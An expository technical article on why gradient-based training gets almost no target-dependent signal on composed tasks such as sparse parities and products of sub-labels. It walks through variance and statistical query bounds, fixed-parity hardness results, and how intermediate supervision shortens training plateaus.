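# Why gradients carry little signal in composed learning tasks, and how intermediate supervision restores it

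## Composed tasks and two meanings of a vanishing gradient

A composed task is one whose answer depends on the answers to several smaller problems. For example, to add up the figures on a photographed receipt, a program must first recognise each digit. Neural networks learn such tasks from examples by making many small adjustments to their internal numbers. They can often learn each of the smaller problems easily, but on some composed tasks they make no visible progress when the examples give only the final answer. The cause is the gradient, which sets the direction of each adjustment. When the smaller problems are combined in certain ways, the gradient hardly depends on what the network has to learn. Providing correct answers to the intermediate steps, or easier examples, can restore the missing information.

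*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes a simple composed task. Each input consists of $k$ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and each image shows one straight line. An image's sub-label is +1 if its line slopes upwards and −1 if it slopes downwards. The final label is the product of the $k$ sub-labels, so three images whose lines slope up, down and down have the final label (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1. The target function, $h$, assigns the correct final label to every possible input.

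### Training on the final label

A natural network for this task has two parts. The first part looks at one picture at a time and outputs a score, and the second part takes the $k$ scores and outputs a guess at the final label. Both contain adjustable numbers, the weights, which together form a long vector $\mathbf{w}$. Write $p_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{x})$ for the network's output on input $\mathbf{x}$. A loss $\ell$ measures how far this output lies from the correct label; the squared difference is a common choice. Training tries to make the average loss over random inputs small:

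$$F_h(\mathbf{w}) = \text{average over random } \mathbf{x} \text{ of } \ell(p_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{x}), h(\mathbf{x}))$$

The gradient $\nabla F_h(\mathbf{w})$ lists, for every weight, how fast the average loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction and repeats. In the notation of Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, one update is

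$$\mathbf{w}_{t+1} = \mathbf{w}_t - \eta_t \nabla F_h(\mathbf{w}_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Nobody can average over all possible pictures, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one random example or a small batch. Whatever the network learns about $h$ has to reach the weights through these estimates.

End-to-end training uses only the final label. The first part of the network therefore has to learn to detect slopes indirectly, through the gradient, because slopes help predict that label. Intermediate supervision adds a second loss, which compares the score for each picture with its sub-label. The network and the pictures stay the same.

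End-to-end training is appealing largely for practical reasons. For ten thousand groups of five pictures, it needs ten thousand final labels rather than fifty thousand sub-labels. Sub-labels also require someone to know in advance that slope is the relevant property. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept both advantages and add that end-to-end training may permit more expressive architectures. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, adds that every update serves the final goal instead of an auxiliary one, and that the method removes the need for a human expert. He objects that engineers divide a hard problem into modules when they design a network, then discard that division when they train it.

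This choice now arises in training language models. Many of them write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares training on the final answer alone with training that also reveals the steps. In the setting of *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), an end-to-end learner makes only one labelling query per problem, but the paper cites a proof that such a learner can need a number of examples that grows in proportion to the number of steps. In reinforcement learning, a checker might only accept or reject the final answer, and *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) investigates which compositions a model can still learn from that feedback.

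### Parity

The parity of a set of ±1 bits is their product, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. The final label in the picture task is therefore the parity of the $k$ sub-labels.

A second version of the problem replaces the pictures with a string of $d$ random bits. The label is the product of $k$ of those bits, a function called a $k$-sparse parity, and the other bits don't affect it. The learner can read the bits directly but has to work out from labeled strings which ones matter, whereas in the picture task every picture matters and the learner has to work out how to read one.

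Three bits are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the target is $x_1x_2$ and a learner guesses $x_1x_3$, which has one of the two bits right.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Target $x_1x_2$ | Guess $x_1x_3$ | Guess correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
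| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | yes |

The guess is correct on four of the eight inputs, the same as chance. The correlation of two functions is the average of their product over random inputs. Here the product of $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ is $x_2x_3$, because $x_1$ squared is 1, and $x_2x_3$ is +1 as often as −1, so the correlation is zero. Functions with correlation zero are orthogonal, and the same cancellation makes any two different parities orthogonal on uniformly random bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner therefore cannot tell from a guessed set's accuracy which of its members are right, unless the whole set is right. With 50 bits and $k = 3$ there are 19,600 possible sets, and all but one of them score 50 per cent.

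Networks can still learn sparse parity. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on up to 30 bits with $k$ between 2 and 4, and found settings in which SGD solved the problem within 100,000 steps. A network halfway through training is not itself a parity, and its gradient can slightly favour the relevant bits long before accuracy improves. However, the number of steps grew roughly like $d$ raised to a multiple of $k$, so larger problems soon become impractical.

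### The older problem: an error signal that fades on the way back

In most textbooks, "vanishing gradient" instead refers to an error signal that shrinks as it passes backward through a network's layers. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient, starts at the output layer and works back to the first. At each layer it multiplies the error signal by a factor that depends on the weights and on the slope of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. If most of these factors are below 1, little of the signal reaches the early layers. The problem is severe in recurrent networks because they read a sequence one step at a time with the same weights, so a sequence of 100 steps behaves like a network 100 layers deep.

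Sepp Hochreiter analysed the effect in a diploma thesis of 1991. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult*, showed that gradient methods face a harder and harder problem as the relevant events move further apart in time. The arithmetic appears in a later article by Hochreiter, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. Along any one path back through $q$ steps, the error picks up the factor

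$$\prod_{m=1}^{q} f'(\text{net}_m)\, w_m$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the activation function, $\text{net}_m$ the input to the unit at that step and $w_m$ the weight. The logistic sigmoid, the usual activation function at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25. With weights of 1, ten steps therefore leave at most $0.25^{10}$ of the error, about one millionth. Much larger weights do not help, because they drive the sigmoid into its flat ends, where the slope is close to zero. A larger learning rate does not help either: it enlarges the influence of recent inputs by the same factor as that of distant ones.

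Hochreiter also compared methods on a task in which the network had to remember one symbol until the end of a sequence. A standard gradient method succeeded in up to 78 per cent of runs when the delay was 4 steps, but never when it was 10, even after five million training sequences. Long short-term memory (LSTM) is an architecture with special units that keep the backward error constant and gates that control what enters them. It succeeded in every run with a delay of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences.

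Other repairs also change the factors in that product. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extended the analysis to whole weight matrices and noted that the steepest slope of tanh, another activation function, is 1, four times that of the sigmoid. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, $\mathbf{x}_{l+1} = \mathbf{x}_l + \mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x}_l)$, so each block's derivative contains a 1 that does not depend on the weights. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested how much this 1 matters by halving the $\mathbf{x}_l$ term in all 54 blocks of a 110-layer image classifier. The direct path through the blocks then carried a factor of $0.5^{54}$, about $6 \times 10^{-17}$, and the test error rose from 6.61 per cent to above 20 per cent.

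Training can still go badly when gradients are of normal size. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) report in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that careful initialisation and normalisation layers had by then largely solved the older problem of vanishing gradients. Yet their plain 34-layer network trained worse than an 18-layer one, even though its backward gradients were of normal size. Residual connections fixed this too, for reasons the paper left open.

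### A gradient that barely reacts to the target

In the picture task, by contrast, the gradient may be of ordinary length but hardly depends on the target when $k$ is large. Suppose one candidate target multiplies the slopes of the lines, and another multiplies some unrelated yes/no property of the same pictures, such as whether the line lies in the left half. At the same weights, the gradients computed with labels from the two targets become almost identical as $k$ grows, so the network takes nearly the same step whichever target produced its labels. Their shared part can still help, for instance by pulling overconfident guesses back towards zero, but the network cannot learn to read slopes from it.

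The gradient signal is the part of the gradient that changes when the target changes. Shamir found the same condition in a different family of functions, waves that repeat along an unknown direction. For these functions, the gradient contains "virtually no signal" about the target at nearly every setting of the weights. The obstacle is that the loss surface can be flat almost everywhere except close to the solution, not that it has many bad local minima.

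That flatness makes gradient size a poor way to tell the two problems apart, because the whole gradient may be small here too once the shared part has nothing left to correct. The last layers provide a better test. If the error fades on its way back, they still receive a strong gradient that changes with the target, and only the early layers lack one. If the gradient lacks information about the target, no layer receives such a gradient. Gates and shortcuts still carry the error back faithfully in this case, but that error is nearly the same for every target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound on the gradient signal that holds for any architecture if the candidate targets are numerous and mutually orthogonal.

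The bound limits what a better architecture can do by itself, but it does not rule out every form of gradient training. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) observes that the bound gives a strong reason to expect failure, though it does not prove that SGD fails, since the right algorithm could reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual random inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can learn parities from a suitable starting point, whereas gradient descent with a little added noise cannot learn them in a polynomial number of steps.

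Ordinary networks have no such tailored start. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) summarises recent work showing that they learn parities efficiently when $k$ stays constant and fail when $k$ and $d-k$ both grow with $d$. The parity of all $d$ bits is a special case because there is only one such function, so there is nothing to search for. Even so, Abbe and colleagues found that networks learn it when the initial weights are random ±1 values, but not when enough Gaussian noise is added to those weights. For parities in general, *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports that researchers still believe end-to-end learning is hard for gradient-trained networks, even when every label is correct.

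Experiments on composed networks often mix the two problems. In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, Nye and Saxe (2018) built a deep network by hand that computed the parity of all its input bits exactly, added random noise to its weights, and then trained it. Training recovered the solution when the noise was small but not when it was large, even when they trained only the connections that the solution uses. So training can fail to find the right weights even when the network has the right wiring to compute the answer.

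Glasmachers chained together small modules of 94 weights that each had only to pass on one of ten symbols unchanged. Each extra module multiplied the training effort by about ten, and with five modules, eight out of ten runs had not finished after a billion gradient computations. Both studies used layers of sigmoids, so a fading error signal may account for part of either result, and both used a single fixed function as the target. Isolating the second problem requires keeping the network the same while varying the target.

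## Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

Keep the network and its weights fixed, and let only the target vary. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a finite set of candidate targets, any of which might have produced the labels, and pick one of them, $h$, at random. The gradient variance over targets is the average squared distance between the gradient for $h$ and the mean gradient over all the candidates:

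$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{H}, F, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left\| \nabla F_h(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{E}_{h'} \nabla F_{h'}(\mathbf{w}) \right\|^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and its subscript shows what varies. The variance measures the size of the gradient signal at $\mathbf{w}$.

### The bound and its proof

Theorem 1 of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limits this variance by counting the candidates. It has three conditions:

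- Any two different candidates are orthogonal, and each has an average square of at most 1. Every function with values ±1 meets the second requirement.
- The network's output is differentiable with respect to its weights, and the average squared length of that derivative is at most $G(\mathbf{w})^2$. The number $G(\mathbf{w})$ measures how sharply the output changes when the weights change slightly.
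- The loss is half the squared difference between output and label, or, for ±1 labels, a classification loss that depends only on the product of the two, such as the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - p_{\mathbf{w}}h)$.

Under these conditions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{H}, F, \mathbf{w}) \le \frac{G(\mathbf{w})^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidates. The proof for the squared loss is short. Write $\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})$ for the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights, one entry $g_j$ per weight. The chain rule gives

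$$\nabla F_h(\mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[(p_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{x}) - h(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[p_{\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{g}] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[h\,\mathbf{g}]$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[p_{\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{g}]$ does not contain the target $h$, so it is the same for every candidate. Only $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[h\,\mathbf{g}]$ depends on $h$, and its entry for weight $j$ is the correlation of $h$ with $g_j$. The variance is therefore at most the average squared length of $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[h\,\mathbf{g}]$ over the candidates.

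Bessel's inequality now limits these correlations. In ordinary space, the squared length of an arrow equals the sum of its squared components along perpendicular axes, and leaving out some of the axes can only make the sum smaller. The same holds for functions, with correlation in place of the component along an axis. Each $g_j$ thus has a fixed total of squared correlation, at most $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[g_j^2]$, across all the orthogonal candidates together. The total may sit on one candidate or spread over many, but the average per candidate is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[g_j^2]/|\mathcal{H}|$. Adding up over the weights gives the theorem:

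$$\mathbb{E}_h \left\| \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[h\,\mathbf{g}] \right\|^2 = \sum_j \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{i} \left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[h_i\, g_j]\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_j \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[g_j^2] \le \frac{G(\mathbf{w})^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

A classification loss $r(h\,p_{\mathbf{w}})$ splits in the same way. Since $h$ is always +1 or −1,

$$r(h\,p_{\mathbf{w}}) = \frac{r(p_{\mathbf{w}}) + r(-p_{\mathbf{w}})}{2} + h \cdot \frac{r(p_{\mathbf{w}}) - r(-p_{\mathbf{w}})}{2}$$

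and only the second fraction comes with a factor $h$. As long as the slope of $r$ stays between −1 and 1, its derivative is no longer than $\mathbf{g}$, and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged.

The architecture enters the argument only through $G$, so a larger network would help only if $G^2$ grew about as fast as the number of candidates. However, the theorem applies to weights chosen without knowledge of the target. Near the solution for a particular $h$, the gradient can depend strongly on whether $h$ is the target, but it is nearly the same there for almost all the other candidate targets.

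### Parities as candidates

Parities meet the orthogonality condition exactly, by the same cancellation as in the three-bit example. When two different parities are multiplied, every shared bit squares to 1, leaving the parity of the remaining bits, which averages to zero. There are $2^d$ subsets of $d$ bits, so there are $2^d$ mutually orthogonal parities.

The table gives the resulting bounds in units where $G = 1$. The variance is a squared length, so its square root limits the typical length of the gradient signal.

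| Candidate targets | Number of candidates | Largest possible variance | Largest typical signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities of 3 bits out of 50 | 19,600 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/140 |
| All parities on 30 bits | 1,073,741,824 | 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/32,768 |
| Parities of 8 bits out of 64 | 4,426,165,368 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/66,500 |
| Parities of 32 bits out of 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1/1,350,000,000 |

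A parity of only eight bits can thus be as well hidden as an arbitrary parity on 30, provided that the eight lie among 64. (For products of signs that a network must first learn to read, as in the picture task, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a separate theorem.)

They also ran an experiment with random parities. For each input length $d$, they chose a random subset of the bits, containing half of them on average, and trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units on the hinge loss. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and a layer of $3d/2$ such units is enough to represent any parity on $d$ bits. The accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as $d$ grew. At around $d = 30$, the network did no better than chance in any reasonable time. They measured accuracy rather than gradients, so the result agrees with the theorem but doesn't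 show directly that a small variance caused the failure.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) tested the last case in the table, 32 bits out of 64. They trained a one-layer transformer, applied repeatedly to its own output, on 100,000 examples with final labels only. The loss levelled off almost at once, with outputs close to zero for every input, and using several layers did not help.

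*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even without bad local minima, another possible explanation for such failures. The paper considers a tree of small tables of adjustable numbers, where each table combines two inputs into one output. Such a tree can represent the parity of all its input bits exactly, and the paper proves that there are no spurious local minima of minimum norm. Gradient descent still cannot learn the class of parities in a polynomial number of steps.

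### From a small signal to failed learning

With exact gradients, a learner could in principle subtract the part that is the same for every target and amplify the small remainder that depends on the target. The proofs of failure therefore also assume that the learner knows each gradient only up to a small error.

Shamir models this with a gradient oracle, an imaginary procedure that takes any weights $\mathbf{w}$ and returns a vector within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true gradient. In the proof, the oracle returns the mean gradient over all candidates if that mean is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gradient, and returns the true gradient otherwise.

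The learner must choose its starting weights before it knows anything about the target. By Chebyshev's inequality, the fraction of candidates whose gradient at those weights lies further than $\varepsilon$ from the mean is at most $\mathrm{Var}/\varepsilon^2$. The oracle returns the mean for all the others, so the learner moves to the same second point for each of them. The same argument applies at each later step. After $T$ steps, training has been identical for all but a fraction of at most $T \cdot \mathrm{Var}/\varepsilon^2$ of the candidates.

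For all parities on 30 bits, with $G$ at most 1 and an error of 0.01, each step can separate at most about nine targets in a million from the rest. After 10,000 steps, more than 90 per cent of the targets have therefore still led to exactly the same weights. These targets share one final network, and by Bessel's inequality a single function cannot correlate well with more than a few parities.

Shamir sets $\varepsilon$ to the cube root of the bound on the variance, which makes the fraction lost at each step equal to $\varepsilon$. When the variance is exponentially small, an exponentially small error therefore hides the target for an exponentially large number of steps. He considers this model realistic because such an error soon falls below the precision of a computer's arithmetic. Rescaling the gradient to a normal length does not help, because the enormous scaling factor required would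 magnify the error along with the signal.

### Statistical queries

This reasoning is older than deep learning. In the 1990s Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries to study learning from imperfect data. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* notes that only a few learning algorithms had previously been proven to tolerate noise. A statistical query learner submits a function $q(\mathbf{x}, y)$ of an input and its label, together with a tolerance $\tau$, and receives some number within $\tau$ of the average of $q$ over the data. It never sees a labelled example. A learner that has examples can compute such an answer by averaging $q$ over roughly $1/\tau^2$ of them.

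Each entry of a gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with approximate gradients is a statistical query method. Many other methods have statistical query versions. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) lists support vector machines, principal component analysis, k-means and simulated annealing among them. The few methods without one include variants of Gaussian elimination, which manipulate individual examples.

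In 1994, Blum, Furst and colleagues gave a lower bound on the number of queries a learner needs, based on the statistical query dimension of a class. This is the largest number $D$ such that the class contains $D$ functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most $1/D$ in size. A learner that uses tolerances of at least $\tau$ must make at least $(D\tau^2 - 1)/2$ queries. For the parities of 32 bits out of 64, $D$ is at least $1.8 \times 10^{18}$, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 needs more than 90 trillion queries. One gradient of a network with a million weights provides the answers to a million queries, so the learner would still need at least about 90 million gradients.

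With ±1 labels, every query splits into a part that does not involve the target and a correlation between the target and some fixed function. Again by Bessel's inequality, that function can have a correlation above $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ orthogonal candidates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that one query can therefore test only about $1/\tau^2$ of the $2^d$ parities. If the answer is zero, as it nearly always can be, the learner rules out only those parities and must make another query.

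### Random errors instead of chosen ones

All these proofs allow the worst possible error. Shamir's oracle returns the mean gradient whenever its error allowance permits, which removes the part of the gradient that depends on the target. Statistical query bounds also allow an answer of zero whenever zero lies within the tolerance. Real training has no such adversary, and the random error in each batch's gradient averages out over many batches, while a consistent signal adds up even if it is weak. Kim and Suzuki point out that a hardness theorem for parities by Wies and colleagues holds only for certain adversarial errors, although the original statement covered any error of the given size.

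Real training also uses a finite set of examples, on which different parities are no longer exactly orthogonal. On 100,000 examples, two random parities typically have a correlation of about 0.003 by chance, far larger than the signal in the last three rows of the table. Kim and Suzuki extended the theorem to finite samples for parities whose size grows in proportion to $d$, but their result is weaker. With polynomially many examples, it guarantees failure only for a limited polynomial number of steps and for errors that shrink polynomially rather than exponentially. Larger samples strengthen the guarantee because they leave less accidental correlation.

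Reyzin describes an "honest" oracle, due to Yang, that removes the adversary by drawing fresh examples for every query and returning their actual average. Yang proved that a learner with this oracle still needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the statistical query dimension, which for parities on $d$ bits is $2^d$. This limit does not apply to SGD, because an honest query returns the average of a single ±1 quantity, while the gradient on one example gives a precise number for every weight. A specially built network can therefore learn parities by SGD.

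The gap matters in practice because statistical query bounds can be wrong about how standard methods perform. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, list several problems, including estimating the mean of random matrices, for which the bounds understate what standard methods can do. They then prove limits for ordinary SGD, with one random example per step and no added noise. The targets they study depend on the input only through a few unknown directions in a space of high dimension $d$.

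Barzilai and Shamir treat training as a random walk. In a network with a single hidden unit with weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, each SGD step adds $-\eta\, a_t \mathbf{x}_t$ to $\mathbf{w}$, a multiple of the current input $\mathbf{x}_t$, where $a_t$ depends on the loss. If the $a_t$ were constants and the inputs were standard Gaussian vectors, $\mathbf{w}$ would wander in a random direction, and the cosine of its angle to any one relevant direction would stay around $1/\sqrt{d}$. In reality, $a_t$ depends on the current input and on everything before it. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the result still roughly holds if the average gradient is close to zero while $\mathbf{w}$ is poorly aligned with the relevant directions, and if no rare, very large values of $a_t$ dominate the walk.

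One consequence is that standard SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn periodic functions of an unknown direction, a continuous counterpart of parities, in a number of steps polynomial in $d$. The proof needs conditions on the size of the gradients, but no adversary. Some such conditions are unavoidable because SGD can learn parities on a suitably contrived network.

### A single fixed target

Theorem 1 describes an average over candidate targets, but someone who trains a network on the parity of the first eight bits out of 64 has only one target, rather than all 4.4 billion eight-bit parities. With a single candidate, the bound becomes $G^2/1$ and rules out nothing. Statistical query bounds have the same weakness, because a learner that always outputs that parity solves the problem without any queries.

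Symmetry answers the objection for many targets. A fully connected network with random initial weights treats all input positions alike, so it is as likely to learn the parity of the first eight bits as that of any other eight. Its average chance of success over all sets of eight bits is therefore its chance for each set. Abbe and Boix-Adsera used this symmetry in 2022 to prove that certain fixed parities are hard to learn.

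The method fails when few sets are the same size as the target set. With 30 bits, for example, there are only 30 sets of size 29 and one of size 30. Yet in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) say that the parity of all the bits is no easier for gradient methods to learn in practice than the parity of a smaller set. They aim to explain this with a theorem about each parity separately.

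They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which can represent the parity of a set $S$ exactly with $|S| + 1$ units. Their loss is minus the correlation between the network's output and the label, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0 and a perfect one has a loss of −1. For a hidden unit with weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, bias $b_j$ and output weight $u_j$, the gradient with respect to $\mathbf{w}_j$ is

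$$-u_j\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\, p_S(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j > 0\} \cdot \mathbf{x} \,\right]$$

where $p_S$ is the parity of $S$ and the middle factor is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Apart from the factor $\mathbf{x}$, the average is the correlation between the parity and the unit's on/off pattern. Every function of $d$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, and this correlation is the weight of $p_S$ in the sum, known as a Fourier coefficient.

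Shoshani and Shamir prove that, for Gaussian random weights and zero bias, the average square of this coefficient is below $6e^{-|S|/4}$. For a parity of 100 bits, that is less than $10^{-10}$. To calculate the square, they take two independent inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ and find the probability that a random unit is active on both. By symmetry, this probability depends only on $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}$, the number of positions where the inputs agree minus the number where they differ. They expand the probability in powers of $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}$. A power can contribute only if its expansion has a term containing $x_i y_i$ for every bit $i$ in $S$, so all powers below $|S|$ contribute nothing. The remaining contributions are small.

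The training method is perturbed gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. Since the gradient is tiny at almost all weights, the noise dominates and the weights follow nearly a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach the rare regions where the gradient is large. After $T$ steps, the loss is still within $e^{-|S|/18}$ of zero with high probability, unless $T$ or some other parameter is exponentially large in $|S|$. This result holds for any fixed parity of sufficient size, including the parity of all the bits, and does not need adversarial noise.

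The rare regions help explain Abbe and colleagues' finding that networks can learn the parity of all the bits from random ±1 initial weights. If all of a unit's weights have the same size, its Fourier coefficient for that parity can be as large as roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is not exponentially small. Random ±1 weights all have the same size, so the network starts in one of these regions.

When there is only one target, Abbe and colleagues replace the gradient variance with the average squared distance between the gradient for the true labels and the gradient for labels from a fair coin. If this distance is exponentially small at the initial weights, noisy gradient descent with the same correlation loss stays near chance for any polynomial number of steps, under some technical conditions. The result applies to any network with a linear output layer. They use it to show that two-layer ReLU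 networks with Gaussian initial weights cannot learn any fixed parity of at least half the bits.

These theorems describe how the difficulty grows, but not the problem size at which it begins. With noise of unit variance and a hidden layer of width $10d$, Shoshani and Shamir's theorem requires a parity of more than 1,300 bits, whereas training already stalled near $d = 30$ in the experiment. Their proof also depends on the correlation loss and on noise that is equally strong in all directions, so it does not cover ordinary SGD, whose noise depends on the examples and differs between directions. For the more usual squared loss, they could prove a similar result only for a single ReLU unit. Such a unit cannot represent a parity, but for an even number of bits it can improve on the trivial loss of 1 by at least $1/(8|S|^2)$, and perturbed gradient descent fails to find even that improvement.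 They conjecture that parities are hard for SGD on an extremely broad class of architectures, but which architectures belong to that class remains open.

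## How a product of sub-labels shrinks the signal

The number of candidate targets limits the signal. A simplified version of the picture task shows how multiplying sub-labels makes the signal small, which that limit alone doesn't explain. One part of the network, the sub-predictor $s$, gives each picture a score between −1 and +1, and the network outputs the product of the $k$ scores. The network combines the scores correctly from the start, so it only has to learn to read slopes.

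Let $y(\mathbf{x})$ be the true sub-label of picture $\mathbf{x}$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and sub-label:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[s(\mathbf{x})\,y(\mathbf{x})]$$

Blind guessing gives $\rho = 0$ and perfect reading gives $\rho = 1$. If every score is +1 or −1, then $\rho = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, so a sub-predictor that is right on 55% of pictures has $\rho = 0.1$.

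### From a correlation to its k-th power

Take the loss on one example to be minus the prediction times the final label. The $k$ pictures are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{l=1}^{k} s(\mathbf{x}_l) \cdot \prod_{l=1}^{k} y(\mathbf{x}_l)\right] = -\prod_{l=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}\left[s(\mathbf{x}_l)\,y(\mathbf{x}_l)\right] = -\rho^k$$

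The gradient of this loss is $-k\rho^{k-1}\nabla\rho$. Intermediate supervision applies the same kind of loss to each picture and its sub-label. These losses sum to $-k\rho$, which has gradient $-k\nabla\rho$. The two gradients lie along the same line, but the end-to-end gradient is smaller by a factor of $\rho^{k-1}$. At $\rho = 0.1$, that factor is one hundredth for three pictures and one billionth for ten. The squared loss gives the same factor when all scores are ±1, because the squared difference between prediction and label is then 2 minus twice their product.

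Improving the network's score for the first picture requires that picture's sub-label, but training provides only the final label. Multiplying the final label by the network's scores for the other pictures gives an estimate of the missing sub-label. With ±1 scores, this estimate is correct if the network has misclassified an even number of the other pictures, and wrong otherwise. For $\rho = 0.1$, it is correct 50.5 per cent of the time when $k = 3$, and 50.00000005 per cent of the time when $k = 10$. Each example still changes the weights as much as the true sub-label would, but nearly half of these changes are in the wrong direction and cancel almost all of the others.

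### A long plateau, then sudden success

The same factor determines how long training takes. Suppose that $\rho$ is itself the only weight, $w$, and that training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The weight then moves at a speed equal to minus the gradient:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = k\,w^{k-1}$$

Starting from $w_0$, it reaches $w = 1$ after a time

$$T = \frac{w_0^{2-k} - 1}{k(k-2)}$$

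for any $k$ except 2, where the time is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/w_0)$. With sub-labels, the speed is always $k$ and the time is $(1 - w_0)/k$. The table starts every run at $w_0 = 0.1$.

| Number of pictures $k$ | Gradient from final label ÷ gradient from sub-labels, at the start | Time with final label only | Time with sub-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.3 |
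| 5 | 0.0001 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,250,000 | 0.09 |

With ten pictures, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.2 takes 99.6 per cent of the 1.25 million time units. When $\rho$ reaches 0.5, only about three units remain. At that point the sub-predictor classifies 75 per cent of pictures correctly, but the product of ten scores matches the final label on just 50.05 per cent of examples. Accuracy on the final label rises to 100 per cent in those last three units, so a plot of it would look flat and then jump, even though the sub-predictor had been improving all along.

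A better start makes the plateau much shorter. From $w_0 = 0.5$, ten pictures take 3.2 units. If the correlation $\rho$ starts slightly below zero, the outcome depends on whether $k$ is even or odd. For even $k$, $\rho$ moves towards −1, where the network gets the direction of every slope wrong and the errors cancel in the product. For odd $k$ of at least 3, $\rho$ rises slowly towards zero and never passes it. If $\rho$ starts at exactly zero, there is no gradient for any $k$ above 1.

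Networks with many inputs start close to that point. A random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any fixed direction, which is 1/28 for 28-by-28-pixel images. From $w_0 = 1/28$, the flow takes 9 time units for $k = 3$ and nearly five billion for $k = 10$.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proves that SGD behaves in much the same way. The learner estimates an unknown direction in $N$ dimensions, uses each example once and rescales its estimate to length 1 after every step. The average loss depends only on the correlation $m$ between the estimate and the true direction. The problem's information exponent is the order of the first nonzero derivative of this loss at $m = 0$. A loss of $-\rho^k$ thus has information exponent $k$, and near $m = 0$ the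 average step increases $m$ by an amount proportional to $m^{k-1}$, as in the plateau equation.

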